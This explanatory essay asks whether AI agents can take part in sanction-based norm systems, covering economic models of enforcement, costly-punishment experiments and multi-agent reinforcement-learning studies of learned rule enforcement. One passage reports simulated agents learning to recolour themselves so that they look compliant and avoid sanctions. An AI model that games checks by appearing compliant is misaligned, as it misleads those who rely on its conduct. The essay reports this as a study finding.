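# Whether AI agents can take part in sanction-based norm systems

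## What does a sanction-based norm system require of its members?

In a sanction-based norm system, the members of a group uphold shared standards by penalizing people who break them. Such systems are much older than police forces and still operate alongside them. Suppose a cloth merchant takes payment for ten bolts of linen but delivers eight. The buyer complains, word spreads, and over the next few weeks other buyers start buying elsewhere, including some who always got full measure from him. The merchant has broken a *norm*, a shared standard that marks some acts as wrong in a group and that the group upholds through its responses to them. The lost business is a *sanction*, which is any response that leaves a violator worse off for the violation, including criticism, mockery, exclusion and fines. The buyers he had never cheated who stopped buying from him took part in *third-party punishment*,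 which is sanctioning by someone whom the violation did not harm.

Software has begun to buy and sell as well. An *AI agent* is a system that pursues a goal through a series of its own actions. An essay on AI and democracy from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University illustrates the range of tasks developers have in mind with a test proposed in 2023 by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind. The test is to give an agent $100,000 and tell it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The agent would have to contract with manufacturers, advertise, answer complaints and perhaps hire people, and at each step it could cheat somebody or deal with somebody who cheats. The essay raises concerns about both. Agents that cannot read a community's norms may break them, and agents that never refuse to deal with a violator weaken people's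 incentives to follow those norms, because a cheat who can always find an indifferent trading partner has less to fear.

Whether an AI agent can belong to such a system is a different question from whether it deserves blame or whether a court could make a person behind it pay. For example, a dog can learn from a scolding without deserving it, and a parent can pay for a window that a child broke.

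### How ordinary members keep a norm in force

*Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) builds its account on a case much like the merchant's. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Barry Weingast, a political scientist, wanted to explain how groups can maintain rules that no government enforces, as medieval merchants did, and as people did in gold-rush California before it had a state government.

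The model has one seller and two buyers, who can trade in every period. In each period the seller may get a chance to save money at a buyer's expense. A buyer who feels cheated can respond only by staying away for the next period. By assumption, losing one buyer for one period is not enough to deter the seller, but losing both is. The buyers care only about their own trades, and the seller has no conscience.

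The group first needs a *classification*, a shared sorting of acts into punishable and not punishable. Ordinary members must then voluntarily punish anyone who commits a punishable act, at some loss to themselves and whether or not they were the victim. Compliance follows from this, and nobody has to aim at it. A seller who expects both buyers to walk away if he cheats will earn more by delivering honestly. Theories of norms more often start with the question of why people obey, but here obedience follows from self-interest if the group can solve the problem of punishing.

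The hard part is getting both buyers to stay away on the same occasions. Short measure is an easy case, but the linen might instead arrive a week late or in a slightly different weave. Both buyers can see what happened, yet one may consider it a breach and the other a trifle, each for reasons that depend on her own business and that nobody else can inspect. Hadfield and Weingast call this private standard the buyer's idiosyncratic logic. If each buyer acts on hers alone, only one boycotts at a time and the boycotts fail. The seller also can't avoid committing offences if he doesn't know what each buyer counts as one.

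So the buyers need a public source that classifies acts, and each must know that the other consults the same one. The source can be a court, a guild or the village elders. In small groups it may just be custom, which newcomers learn by seeing which acts go unpunished. The source does not need the power to punish, but it must be clear, general and fairly stable. Otherwise a buyer cannot predict how it will label an act, and so cannot predict how the other buyer will respond.

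A buyer can gain from joining a boycott even when the linen was not hers. In an invented example, a consignment costs 100 and is worth 150 to her, and an unrestrained seller would cheat her one time in five, leaving her with nothing for her money. She can then expect 0.8 × 150 − 100 = 20 from each trade, against 50 from a seller who is always honest. Boycotting for one period costs her 20. But if the shared classification covers half of what she herself regards as cheating, a seller who respects it is worth 35 to her per period, and two periods of the extra 15 more than repay the boycott. She therefore needs to agree with the classification only often enough for these gains to exceed what she loses by boycotting.

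That calculation holds only if her boycott is what keeps the seller honest. In the model it is, because boycotting also signals that the common standard still serves her. If she doesn't join in, the other buyer and the seller infer that it no longer does and stop expecting joint boycotts, so the seller is no longer deterred. This is probably the most fragile part of the model. With only two buyers, one defection is enough to end the joint boycotts. In a market of thousands, hardly anyone will notice if one more customer keeps buying, and it is less clear why she should give up a purchase to send the signal. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay treats the motive for third-party punishment as an open question and mentions two other possibilities. People may have an innate taste for punishing wrongdoers, or the duty to punish may itself be a norm, with sanctions for those who shirk it.

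### When a sanction deters

The seller's side comes down to a comparison. The threat of a sanction deters a violation when

*p* × *L* > *g*

where *p* is the chance that the sanction comes, *L* is what it costs the violator, and *g* is what he gains by the violation.

If the price is still 100 and the goods cost the seller 60 to supply, an honest sale earns him 40. Cheating one buyer saves him the 60. If only that buyer stays away next period, the seller loses 40, so he gains by cheating, but if both buyers stay away, he loses 80, which is more than he saved. Suppose that with probability *p* the buyers agree that the act was a breach and both boycott, and that otherwise neither does. The seller's expected loss is then 80*p*, which exceeds 60 only when *p* is above three quarters. He delivers if *p* is 90 per cent, because he expects cheating to lose him 72, but he cheats if *p* is 70 per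 cent, because the expected loss is only 56. The penalty is the same size in both cases, so his choice depends on how reliably the buyers agree.

The seller must also care about a future loss. If he values next period's money at only 70 per cent of today's, a loss of 80 counts as only 56 to him, so he will cheat even if the boycott is certain. A seller who can easily return next period under a new name, a condition economists call cheap identity, may lose nothing.

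### Do people punish at their own expense?

People do pay to punish others, at least in the laboratory. The usual test is the public goods game. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* describes a version in which four players get 20 money units each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four. If everyone contributes everything, each ends with 32. If one player contributes nothing and the other three contribute everything, the free rider ends with 44 and the others with 24. Each player earns more by keeping their money, whatever the others do. The players then learn who gave what and can spend their own money to punish one another.

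A purely selfish player in a single round would never spend anything on punishment. Yet *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* reports that 83 of the 116 subjects who had the opportunity punished somebody at least once. Contributions averaged 5.6 units a round where players could punish and 1.6 where they could not. In a second pair of conditions, the averages were 3.4 and 0.7. Players who gave less than the average of their co-players received 1.20 units of punishment a round, and those who gave more received 0.35. The finding in the study's title is that peers also use punishment to enforce bad norms. That fits the model, in which the buyers' boycotts suppress whatever the classification marks as punishable, good or bad.

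Every punisher in a public goods game is also one of the free rider's victims, so the game does not isolate third-party punishment. Another design does this by having one player divide money with a second while a third watches and may pay to punish a stingy division. Many onlookers do pay. *Do humans really punish altruistically* (2013) identifies five limitations of this standard design that might inflate the result, so the strength of the tendency in ordinary life is uncertain. The tendency does seem widespread, since *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* found some willingness to pay to punish unequal treatment in all 15 of the diverse populations it covered, though the amount varied substantially. Egas and Riedl varied both the cost of punishing and its impact, and found that punishment maintained cooperation only when a small cost to the punisher imposed a large loss on the player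 punished.

An innate taste for punishing may well explain part of third-party punishment. If it were the only possible motive, software without it could not take part. Hadfield and Weingast's account requires members to pursue their own ends and foresee one another's responses, without requiring that taste or assuming that members are human.

### Five requirements

The list below summarizes the assumptions about members that are implicit in Hadfield and Weingast's model and in the deterrence condition. Hadfield and Weingast do not set out conditions of membership themselves. Four items concern a member as the target of sanctions, and the last concerns it as an enforcer.

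1. The others can identify the target over time. The merchant who cheated in March has to be recognisably the merchant who wants to sell in April.
2. The sanction costs the target something. There must be custom, money, access or some other good that the target would act to keep.
3. The target can connect the cost to the act that brought it on. A merchant who puts his empty shop down to the weather has no reason to measure his linen differently.
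4. The target changes its conduct, either after a sanction or in expectation of one. This property is *sanction sensitivity*.
5. An enforcer punishes what the others punish. Someone who boycotts at random, or by a private code, adds nothing to the seller's reasons for honest dealing in particular.

Humans meet these conditions so routinely that they hardly need stating in the model. A person has one body, a memory and an interest in their own future. The conditions do not include remorse or even the concept of a rule. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) built a version of the model with artificial learners. They treat compliance as avoiding the acts that the group's classification makes punishable, and they assume nothing about whether a learner understands what a rule is. The Knight First Amendment Institute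 essay uses the term "normative competence" for the ability to detect sanctions, trace them to particular acts and adjust.

### What an AI agent consists of

The learners that Köster and colleagues use acquire their behaviour through *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training by trial and reward. At each step the learner receives some information about its surroundings, takes an action and gets a number back, the reward. Its choices come out of a neural network, in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers, which are the *weights*. Training changes the weights by small amounts so that actions which tend to lead to more reward become more likely. The quantity that training pushes up is the expected value of

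*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ the reward one step later, and γ a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The seller who valued next period's money at 70 per cent had a γ of 0.7. A sanction enters this sum as a loss of reward, and a learner that expects the loss has the same kind of reason to avoid the act as the seller has.

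Losses are hard to learn from when they come long after the actions that caused them, because the learner may blame the wrong thing, as the merchant who blames the weather does. In the game that Köster and colleagues designed, one type of berry poisons whoever eats it, but only after 100 time steps, and by then the eater may have picked many other berries. Working out which action caused a later reward or loss is called the *credit assignment problem*.

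Most agents in commercial use are more complicated. They are built around a language model, a neural network that a *developer* such as OpenAI or Anthropic trained first to predict text and then, in part, by reinforcement learning. The model's weights normally do not change while it is in use. An *operator*, the person or organisation that deploys the agent, adds written instructions and connects the model to tools that let it place orders or send messages. Many agents also have a memory, typically a store of notes and past exchanges that the surrounding software feeds back to the model as text. Each running copy is an *instance*, and one set of weights can drive thousands of instances at once for operators who do not know of one another.

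A penalty can affect an AI agent's conduct in two ways. During training, it can alter the model's weights, and so the behaviour of every copy that later runs on them. During use, it does not change the weights and can affect conduct only as information, either in a message that the instance reads while running or in a note in memory that a later instance reads. For example, an instance with no record of a boycott cannot take it into account.

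An AI agent in the merchant's place might run a web shop, take payment for ten bolts and ship eight. The buyers resolve never to deal with it again, but "it" could refer to several things. If they mean the shop's account, the operator can try to open another. The instance that handled the order may have stopped running an hour later. The memory holds the shop's history, but the operator can erase it or copy it into a second shop. The same weights may run a hundred other shops that shipped in full, so boycotting them all would mostly hurt people who did nothing wrong. The operator loses business but may never have told the agent to cheat, and the developer, whose training shaped the agent's habits, may never hear of the matter. The merchant in the market town owned the name, took the money, remembered the boycott and measured out the next order himself. In the web shop, the name belongs to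 an account, the money goes to the operator, the record of the boycott is in a memory file, if anywhere, and the next order depends on weights that the developer fixed before the shop opened.

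## Can learning agents learn to enforce and obey a rule they are given?

The web shop is hard to sanction because one thing may break the rule, another may bear the penalty and a third may handle the next order. In a simulated world, a designer can make all three the same thing. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), a revised version of a 2020 preprint, reports an experiment that does this. Each learner has one neural network, one body and one stream of reward, and it cannot copy itself or return under a new name. The researchers supplied a rule and observed whether groups of these learners would learn to enforce and obey it.

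### The berry world

A population has 12 learners. Each episode lasts 1,000 time steps and places 8 randomly chosen learners in a small two-dimensional world. A learner sees only a patch of coloured pixels around itself. It can move, turn and fire a "punishing beam" at a neighbour. Berries of 24 colours are so plentiful that learners don't need to compete for them, and eating one gives 4 points. Because the networks start with random weights, the learners at first wander about and fire at anything.

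One colour of berry carries the slow poison described earlier. Once the poison takes effect, each further berry is worth 1 point instead of 4, and the loss is very hard to trace to its cause. Köster and colleagues compare this with a custom among some Latin American groups of adding ash when they cook maize. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which helps prevent pellagra, a potentially fatal disease. The cooks generally give tradition as their only reason. A custom like this passes on a causal fact that a single cook would have little chance of discovering.

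Köster and colleagues trained populations under three conditions:

- **No rule.** Learners have to discover the poison for themselves.
- **A useful rule.** Eating the poisonous berry is taboo. Whoever eats it at once changes colour in the view of the other learners, though not in its own, and stays marked until one of them hits it with the beam.
- **A useful rule and a pointless one.** Eating one particular harmless berry brings the same mark as eating the poisonous one.

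Each of the two conditions with rules had 15 populations, and the condition without rules had 5. The mark serves as a classification because it shows every onlooker the same verdict on the same act. The researchers compare it to the "law speaker" of medieval Iceland, who publicly labelled acts unlawful and left it to ordinary people to shun the offender.

### What the payoffs make worthwhile

When a learner fires the beam at another learner, the shooter loses 20 points and the target loses 35. If the target is marked, the shooter also gains 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

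| Event | Learner that acts | Learner that is hit | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats a berry | +4 | | +4 |
| Eats a berry after the poison takes effect | +1 | | +1 |
| Hits a marked learner | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Hits an unmarked learner | −20 | −35 | −55 |

The deterrence condition from the linen market applies directly. The gain from a taboo berry is 4 and the sanction costs 35, so the berry stops paying when

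35*p* > 4

which means when the chance of punishment *p* passes about 11 per cent. The linen seller had to expect a joint boycott three times in four before he turned honest, so these learners are much easier to deter. The figure is simple arithmetic that ignores time and the poison itself. It also treats going hungry as the alternative to the taboo berry. Where a permitted berry is equally close, obeying costs nothing and even a smaller risk should be enough.

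A would-be punisher faces a similar sum. If a share *m* of the learners it hits are marked, the average hit pays

15*m* − 20(1 − *m*)

and this is positive only when *m* is above four sevenths, or about 57 per cent. Firing at random therefore loses points unless most of the group is marked, and a learner has to pick out offenders before punishing can pay. This sum leaves out time as well. A healthy learner could eat nearly four berries for the 15 points that a good hit earns, so a long chase isn't worth it. A poisoned one would have to eat fifteen, so it gives up less by chasing.

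Punishment directly lowers the group's total score, by 20 points for each correct hit. The poison takes 3 points off each berry eaten later, so to make up for the lost points, a correct hit has to prevent that reduction on about seven berries, and a mistaken hit on more than eighteen.

### Enforcement came before compliance

Without a rule, populations never learned to avoid the poison. The time they spent poisoned did not fall over the whole of training.

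Learning agents that were given a rule learned to enforce it and then to obey it. They first stopped hitting unmarked learners, which harms both sides. Hits on marked learners then rose as the populations got better at spotting and catching offenders. Later, both those hits and the number of taboo berries eaten declined. Köster and colleagues use the berry count to rule out the possibility that learners spent less time marked only because their neighbours caught them sooner. Being caught sooner would not by itself make learners eat fewer taboo berries.

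Given the payoffs, it is unsurprising that agents learn to enforce the rule before they learn to obey it. While enforcement is still unreliable, eating a taboo berry is rewarding. An agent that is punished may have eaten several other things since the offence, and it cannot see its own mark. Training can connect the 35-point loss to the berry only when punishment is both likely and quick. After the initial learning, populations with a rule earned more in total than populations without one, even counting all the points they lost through punishment.

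To find out what individual learners had picked up, the researchers also took copies of each network from 20 points in training, switched learning off, and put each copy in an empty room with a single object for up to 30 steps. Copies from populations with a rule came to avoid the poisonous berry, while copies from populations without one did not. No other learner was in the room, so the avoidance was already in the copies' weights and did not depend on a punisher being in sight.

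Among the 15 populations with only the useful rule, those that punished more in the first fifth of training tended to spend less time poisoned in the second fifth, with a correlation of −0.79 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation). In populations that also had the pointless rule, the correlation was −0.39, which could easily be due to chance in so small a sample. The researchers acknowledge that these correlations do not establish causation, because every learner in a population is reacting to all the others.

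### What the pointless rule added

A pointless rule, called a "silly rule" in the literature, is one that gives nobody else a direct material benefit when someone follows it. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) takes an example from ethnographers' work on the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people of Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke every part, including the feathers, and use only dark feathers. Over nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used 9. The others mock the one man who decorates his arrows with bright feathers, and he does not socialise with the rest of the village. These rules matter a great deal to the people who keep them, but their material benefit is hard to see.

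The extra rule in the berry world was wasteful early in training, when populations with two taboo berries ate more taboo berries and punished more than populations with one. But the populations with two taboos eventually ate fewer taboo berries in total, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden, and spent less time poisoned.

The effect on total reward was more modest. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found that the two-rule populations earned significantly more than those with only the useful rule in the fourth, fifth and sixth. The result for the sixth is not significant after correcting for the ten comparisons. By the end, the populations with only the useful rule had caught up, and the pointless rule was still a burden to the populations that had it.

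In the preprint, Köster and colleagues report another benefit of a second taboo. Some populations with one taboo learned to punish accurately but later went back to punishing unmarked learners, while populations with two taboos stayed accurate. The 2022 paper does not repeat this claim. Köster and colleagues also note in the preprint that such instabilities are common in this kind of training, and they leave the cause open, so the evidence for this benefit is weaker than the evidence for faster learning.

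They propose that a second taboo helps by giving learners more offenders to practise enforcement on. Chasing and hitting a marked learner takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, whereas obeying a taboo requires recognising one particular berry. With the extra practice, the population becomes good at enforcement earlier, so other learners promptly and reliably hit one that then tries the poisonous berry.

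Under this explanation, a useful second rule should provide the same practice as a pointless one and also prevent some harm, but the experiment didn't test one. The comparison therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that a rule with no value of its own can still bring a net benefit for a time. The size of that benefit also depends on the details of the world. In the preprint, the researchers varied the number of players, the number of berry types and the delay before the poison takes effect. The advantage tended to grow as the learning problem got harder, but not steadily. Among the group sizes they tried, it was largest at 8 players, the number in the main experiment.

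Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already found a use for pointless rules in a different way. Members of their simulated groups know the rules and how to punish, but not how many other members are willing to punish. In each interaction, an outsider who may break a rule meets two members, a potential victim and a bystander. Some members always punish as bystanders, and signalling this in advance slightly lowers their payoff. The outsider obeys if the bystander has signalled and breaks the rule otherwise. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point when the outsider obeys and loses 1 otherwise. A pointless rule doesn't affect the victim's payoff. Members can quit the group at any time for a payoff of zero, so staying is worthwhile only if more than half of the members are punishers.

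Members estimate the share of punishers by counting. A member who starts with the equivalent of 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers in memory estimates 60 per cent, and one more non-punisher barely changes that (30/51, or 59 per cent). If some upheaval shakes her confidence and she starts again from 1.2 and 0.8, her estimate is still 60 per cent, but a single non-punisher lowers it to 40 per cent (1.2/3). She would then expect to lose points in an important interaction. If nine in ten interactions concern pointless rules, she will on average watch nine more bystanders before the next important one, and she loses almost nothing by watching them.

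Simulations of groups of 100 members supported this when signalling took few points. After a shock to confidence, about three quarters of the groups in which nine in ten interactions were pointless survived beyond 250 units of time, with about 50 members on average. Groups with fewer pointless rules either collapsed or lost most of their members before stabilising. When the researchers also lowered the true share of punishers to 40 per cent, the groups with many pointless rules broke up sooner, which was better for members who were losing by staying. But where members were already confident about one another, pointless rules only lost them points, and when signalling took 0.02 points per interaction, the groups with the most pointless rules collapsed quickly.

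Pointless rules give members information in this model and practice in the berry world. In both, the rules help while members still have something to learn, which fits the finding that their advantage in the berry world disappears late in training.

### How much the researchers supplied

In the berry world, Köster and colleagues solved in advance both problems that the linen buyers had to solve for themselves. The mark determines which acts are breaches, and the 35 points for hitting a marked learner give every onlooker a reason to punish. They acknowledge that they supplied "an exogenously determined and hefty reward" for punishing and have not shown that punishment would evolve.

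Like bounty hunters, these learners are rewarded for punishing, whereas people in public goods games spend their own money to punish. In the populations with no rule, where every shot loses points, learners stopped firing sooner than in any others. This suggests that the reward sustains punishment, but those populations also had no marks. A cleaner test, which the experiment did not include, would mark offenders without rewarding punishers. The researchers suggest that the reward could stand for an inborn drive to punish, or for sanctions on members who fail to punish, but they modelled neither.

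The target's response to a sanction also depends on a choice by the researchers. A hit matters to a learner because they subtract 35 from the reward that training increases. Had they subtracted nothing, learners would have had no reason to avoid the beam. An agent that trains on reward is therefore sanction-sensitive by construction, whether or not it minds being punished. Its designers count the sanction as a loss, and training favours conduct that reduces the loss. Later models often have the same structure. In *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (2024), for instance, a learner loses half a point when it violates a norm and gains half a point when it satisfies one, and it treats a hint of disapproval as a possible sanction with 30 per cent of the weight of a real one.

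Building a loss into the reward is not enough to teach agents to avoid what causes it, though. The poison in the berry world also lowers reward, yet the populations without a rule never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, apparently because the loss came too late for them to connect it to the berry. The researchers could set the size of the penalty in the program, but how quickly and reliably it followed a violation depended on how well the other learners enforced the rule. That speed and reliability determined whether a population learned to obey.

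Köster and Joel Leibo, two of the preprint's four authors, have since joined a broader criticism of this way of modelling norms. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) object that such models depend on payoffs set by the modeller, including those attached to a sanction. They argue that small changes in the order of these payoffs can change the result dramatically, and that there is seldom a principled way to choose them. The objection applies to the berry world, where a perfect hit on a marked target would only break even if it earned 20 points instead of 35, and no learner would gain by punishing. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect people, but their alternative starts from people who have already absorbed a culture. These people act by completing a familiar pattern, in effect answering what someone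 like them does in a situation like this. On that account, a frown can affect conduct without anyone first assigning it points.

Given this criticism, the berry result supports only the claim that trial-and-error learners can acquire the skill of enforcing a rule and the habit of obeying it once someone has supplied the classification and the motives. It is not evidence that an agent will do the same if its training never counted the sanction as a loss.

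### Later tests with unfamiliar rules

The berry experiment dates from when researchers studied norms mainly with small networks that learned everything from scratch. Researchers have since studied several of the things it simplified. Some let agents learn the classification from one another instead of reading it off a mark. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) includes a test of whether norms can emerge and stabilise without explicit sanctions.

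Pointless rules are also useful for testing whether an agent can learn a rule from a group. An agent cannot already know a rule that somebody has just made up, so if it obeys, it must have learned the rule from the others. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 50 such rules into simulated places such as a café or a clothing store. A rule might forbid using one of the exits or require a zigzag queue. The agent being tested is a newcomer with an errand to complete among scripted agents, and a red cross appears over any agent that breaks the rule. Here too, a sanction reduces the newcomer's reward.

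Small networks did badly when Li and colleagues trained two designs from scratch on each rule for a million steps. The newcomer finished its errand without a violation in 8 per cent of test episodes with one design and 13 per cent with the other, and in 2 per cent with both when the layout was new. Nearly all the successes came on rules about where an agent may go, which resemble a berry taboo in that the learner only has to recognise one forbidden thing. Both designs scored zero on rules about timing and queues. The comparison with the berry world is loose, because its learners trained for hundreds of millions of steps and had other learners around them. Still, it suggests that the berry populations' success may depend on long training and a very simple kind of rule.

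One of the two designs completed every errand when Li and colleagues removed the penalties for violations and collisions, but only about one in ten with the penalties in place. The penalties evidently worked mostly by deterring it from the errand, not by teaching it a permitted way to do it. Köster and colleagues had guarded against a mild form of this problem in the berry world. A learner can avoid poison by standing still, so they also measured the group's total reward, which falls if the learners stop foraging.

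Language-model agents do better, but even the strongest that Li and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 5, finished only 55 per cent of episodes without a violation, and it learned mainly from its own violations. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) found in *Reading the Room* that language-model agents tend to copy their neighbours' harmless quirks along with the rule the group enforces. The berry learners didn't have this problem, because the mark identified violations for them.

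## Can learning agents form norms from one another's sanctions?

The learners in the berry world could identify violations by a mark, but newcomers to most human groups have to learn what the group punishes by watching it punish. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave learning agents this task in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. No act is right or wrong when their simulations begin. An act becomes a violation once the group has been punishing similar acts, even if the punishment began by accident.

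### How the agents learn what to punish

The agents can zap one another with a short-range beam. Whenever an agent has another in range, firing counts as disapproval and holding fire counts as approval. These sanctions are public because every agent receives a record of each such decision, including what the agent with the beam could see and whether it fired. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this record to gossip, and to a database in which cars would log every honk. They had the agents share sanctions rather than rewards because a company may want to keep its agents' rewards secret, and because people cannot broadcast theirs. People can honk at a self-driving car, though, so in principle they could belong to the same system.

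The design, which the researchers call the Classifier Norm Model, adds a prediction and a motive to an ordinary reinforcement learner. The prediction comes from a *classifier*, a separate neural network. It takes in a single image, showing what an agent saw just before it fired or held fire, and estimates the probability that the agent fired. Each agent trains its own classifier on the public record. Training reduces the average of

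−*z* log Ψ(*c*) − (1 − *z*) log(1 − Ψ(*c*))

where *c* is the image, Ψ(*c*) is the estimated probability of a zap, and *z* is 1 if the agent fired and 0 if it didn't. If the classifier gives an 80 per cent chance of a zap, its error is about 0.2 when the agent did fire and 1.6 when it did not. Over many examples, the estimates come to match the group's habits.

The motive is an internal reward, which depends on what the agent does and on its own classifier's estimate:

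- +α if it zaps another agent and Ψ is at least 0.5
- −β if it zaps another agent and Ψ is below 0.5
- 0 if it does not zap

An agent gets a small bonus for punishing what it expects the group to punish and a penalty for punishing anything else. In the main experiments, the penalty (β) is twice the bonus (α). An agent that doesn't punish a violation misses the bonus but isn't penalized. Training increases the sum of this internal reward and the agent's reward from the game.

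As in the berry world, the agents' reason to comply is the loss from being hit. The researchers did not add a reward for obedience.

### Two games that require agreement

In the first game, Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share a field of 384 berry patches and can replant any patch in red, green or blue. Berries regrow faster the more patches share their colour, and a patch in a single-colour field regrows three times as fast as one in a field split equally among the three. The group therefore does best if it agrees on one colour, but half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half get 2 for a green berry and 1 for any other. Every agent also has an incentive to eat rather than plant.

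The other game, Clean Up with Startup Problem, has two kinds of pollution and apples worth 1 point each. The apples grow faster the more the amounts of the two kinds of pollution differ. If the agents clean both kinds equally, they are no better off than if they had cleaned nothing. Enough of them have to stop eating and clean the same kind.

Both games let onlookers see what an agent has been doing. An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted or the pollution it last cleaned, and it can turn grey again after eating, so grey suggests a free rider. In an earlier version of the berry game, agents that had established one colour had little left to plant, and they learned to recolour berries rapidly so that others would not mistake them for free riders. This is a common difficulty with sanctions, which reward looking compliant. The researchers changed the rule so that eating seldom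 turns an agent grey once one colour dominates.

A first zap freezes its target for 25 steps and marks it. A second zap while the mark lasts removes the target for another 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score. The mark fades after 50 steps without a second zap. The agent that fires gives up a turn but may benefit, because a frozen rival can't eat nearby berries. Agents therefore have a selfish reason to zap before any norm exists, and the classifiers are trained on these early zaps. Vinitsky and colleagues think the first patterns may be as simple as zapping agents of a certain colour, or zapping anyone who might compete for a visible berry.

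### Why some groups chose the berry nobody preferred

The researchers ran Allelopathic Harvest 20 times and Clean Up 10 times, and compared the results with those of ordinary learners that could zap but had no internal reward. With the Classifier Norm Model, the leading berry colour came to fill more than half the field on average, and the groups in Clean Up concentrated on one kind of pollution. Collective return was higher in both games. It subtracts the points agents lost to zaps and excludes the internal reward, so the agents did better in the game itself.

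The agents achieved this by changing whom they zapped, not by punishing less. They zapped about as often as the ordinary learners in Allelopathic Harvest and more often in Clean Up. Agents that planted nothing, or planted the second most common colour, were more likely to be zapped than those that planted the leading colour, and the agents could learn from this difference.

Several groups settled on blue, even though no agent prefers it. This can happen if, by chance, a few more agents plant blue than red or green early on, and agents tend to zap neighbours who plant nothing. The classifiers learn that the group leaves blue agents alone. The internal reward then encourages agents to zap the others and discourages them from zapping blue agents, so more agents plant blue. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

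The payoffs help to explain why a blue field can last. If agents eat whatever they come across, a berry is worth 1.33 points on average in an evenly mixed field, 1.5 in an all-red or all-green field, and 1 in an all-blue field. But a single-colour field regrows three times as fast as the mixed one, so for every 1.33 points that grow in the mixed field, 3 grow in the blue field and 4.5 in a red or green one. This estimate leaves out the time agents spend planting and zapping, but a blue norm still seems much better than no norm and clearly worse than a red or green one.

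Replacing blue with red would benefit the eight agents that prefer red. Once the change was complete, the other eight would be no worse off, since they get 1 point from either color. But no agent can make the change alone, because a single red patch in a blue field would almost never regrow, and the agent that planted it would turn red and attract zaps. The researchers did see a little drift away from blue in some fields, and they suggest this may be because no agent prefers blue.

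They consider the arbitrariness realistic, because human norms can also preserve inefficient customs or discriminate against a class of people. They also accept that in some games their design might produce only harmful or deeply unfair norms. Nothing in the design would prevent this, since agents decide what to punish based only on what the group already punishes.

### Public records and fixed standards

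To see which parts of the design mattered, Vinitsky and colleagues changed one part at a time and ran Clean Up ten more times for each change. In one test, a classifier could learn only from the sanctions its own agent observed. Groups with this restriction still did better than ordinary learners but worse than groups with public sanctions, probably because each classifier had far fewer examples and so a noisier estimate of the norm. Public sanctions may offer less of an advantage outside a simulation, where gossip and online reviews are incomplete and sometimes inaccurate.

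In another test, the internal reward and penalty were both 0.9, slightly less than the value of an apple. An agent could then gain overall by zapping a blameless rival if doing so got it an extra apple. Collective return fell slightly but stayed above that of the ordinary learners, so the result does not depend on making the penalty twice the reward.

A third change, letting the classifiers keep learning, had a much larger effect. In the main experiments, the researchers stop the classifiers from learning at a fixed point, which is 50 million steps in Clean Up. After that, an agent can still change its behavior, but its classifier's picture of what the group disapproves of stays fixed. Without this cutoff, collective return rose sharply early in training and then quickly fell.

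They could not establish why, but they offer two explanations. Agents may stop free-riding faster than they stop zapping at random, so most of the remaining zaps hit agents that are doing their share. The classifiers would then learn that the group disapproves of work. Alternatively, once free-riding has nearly disappeared, the classifiers may get no more examples of it and stop predicting that the group will punish it, so free-riding returns.

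Freezing the classifier avoids the decay, but the norm then cannot adapt. If conditions in Clean Up changed so that the group needed to clean the other kind of pollution, each agent would still earn a bonus for zapping those who switched. The right fix depends on the cause of the decay. Stored examples of old violations might help a classifier that forgets, but they would help less with one that learns from misdirected zaps. The merchants in Hadfield and Weingast's account do not depend on recent punishments in this way, because they have a court or guild, which the Classifier Norm Model lacks, that can keep a rule in force when nobody has broken it for years and can announce a change to everyone at once.

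### Paying for work that nobody wants

Sanctions can also lead self-interested agents to take on different jobs. In *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022) placed individuals on a ten-by-ten grid, where each interacts with its eight neighbours. In one of their two games, an individual can forage, hunt, clean or stand guard. Hunting gives the highest reward, but only if enough neighbours also hunt. Cleaning and guarding give no reward, but if nobody does them, waste and raids can wipe out everyone's food. Each individual tries out roles and mostly sticks with the one that has rewarded it most so far. Without sanctions, they all become foragers.

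A norm in this model is a table that sets how much food an individual in one role gives to, or takes from, a neighbour in another. For a settlement with heavy waste, one successful norm had hunters take 1.45 from each neighbouring forager and give 0.60 to each neighbouring cleaner. A cleaner surrounded by eight hunters then receives 4.80 a step. If the cleaner switched to hunting and nobody else nearby cleaned, waste would build up until it cancelled all 6 points that hunting brings, so the cleaner does better by cleaning even if it doesn't care about the group.

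Groups with such norms came closer than any other learners to the best arrangement of roles found by a direct search. They outperformed even groups of altruists, in which each agent tried to maximise its neighbours' payoffs.

The individuals learn their roles, but they do not learn to sanction, because everyone applies the same table automatically. The table comes from a search that starts with random numbers, alters them slightly, and keeps a change if it raises the group's average payoff after a small deduction for each rule. Yaman and colleagues interpret this search as cultural evolution. In two of the five versions of a game about a shared pasture, few searches found a norm that kept the pasture productive when the deduction applied, only 4 of 30 in one version and 7 of 30 in the other.

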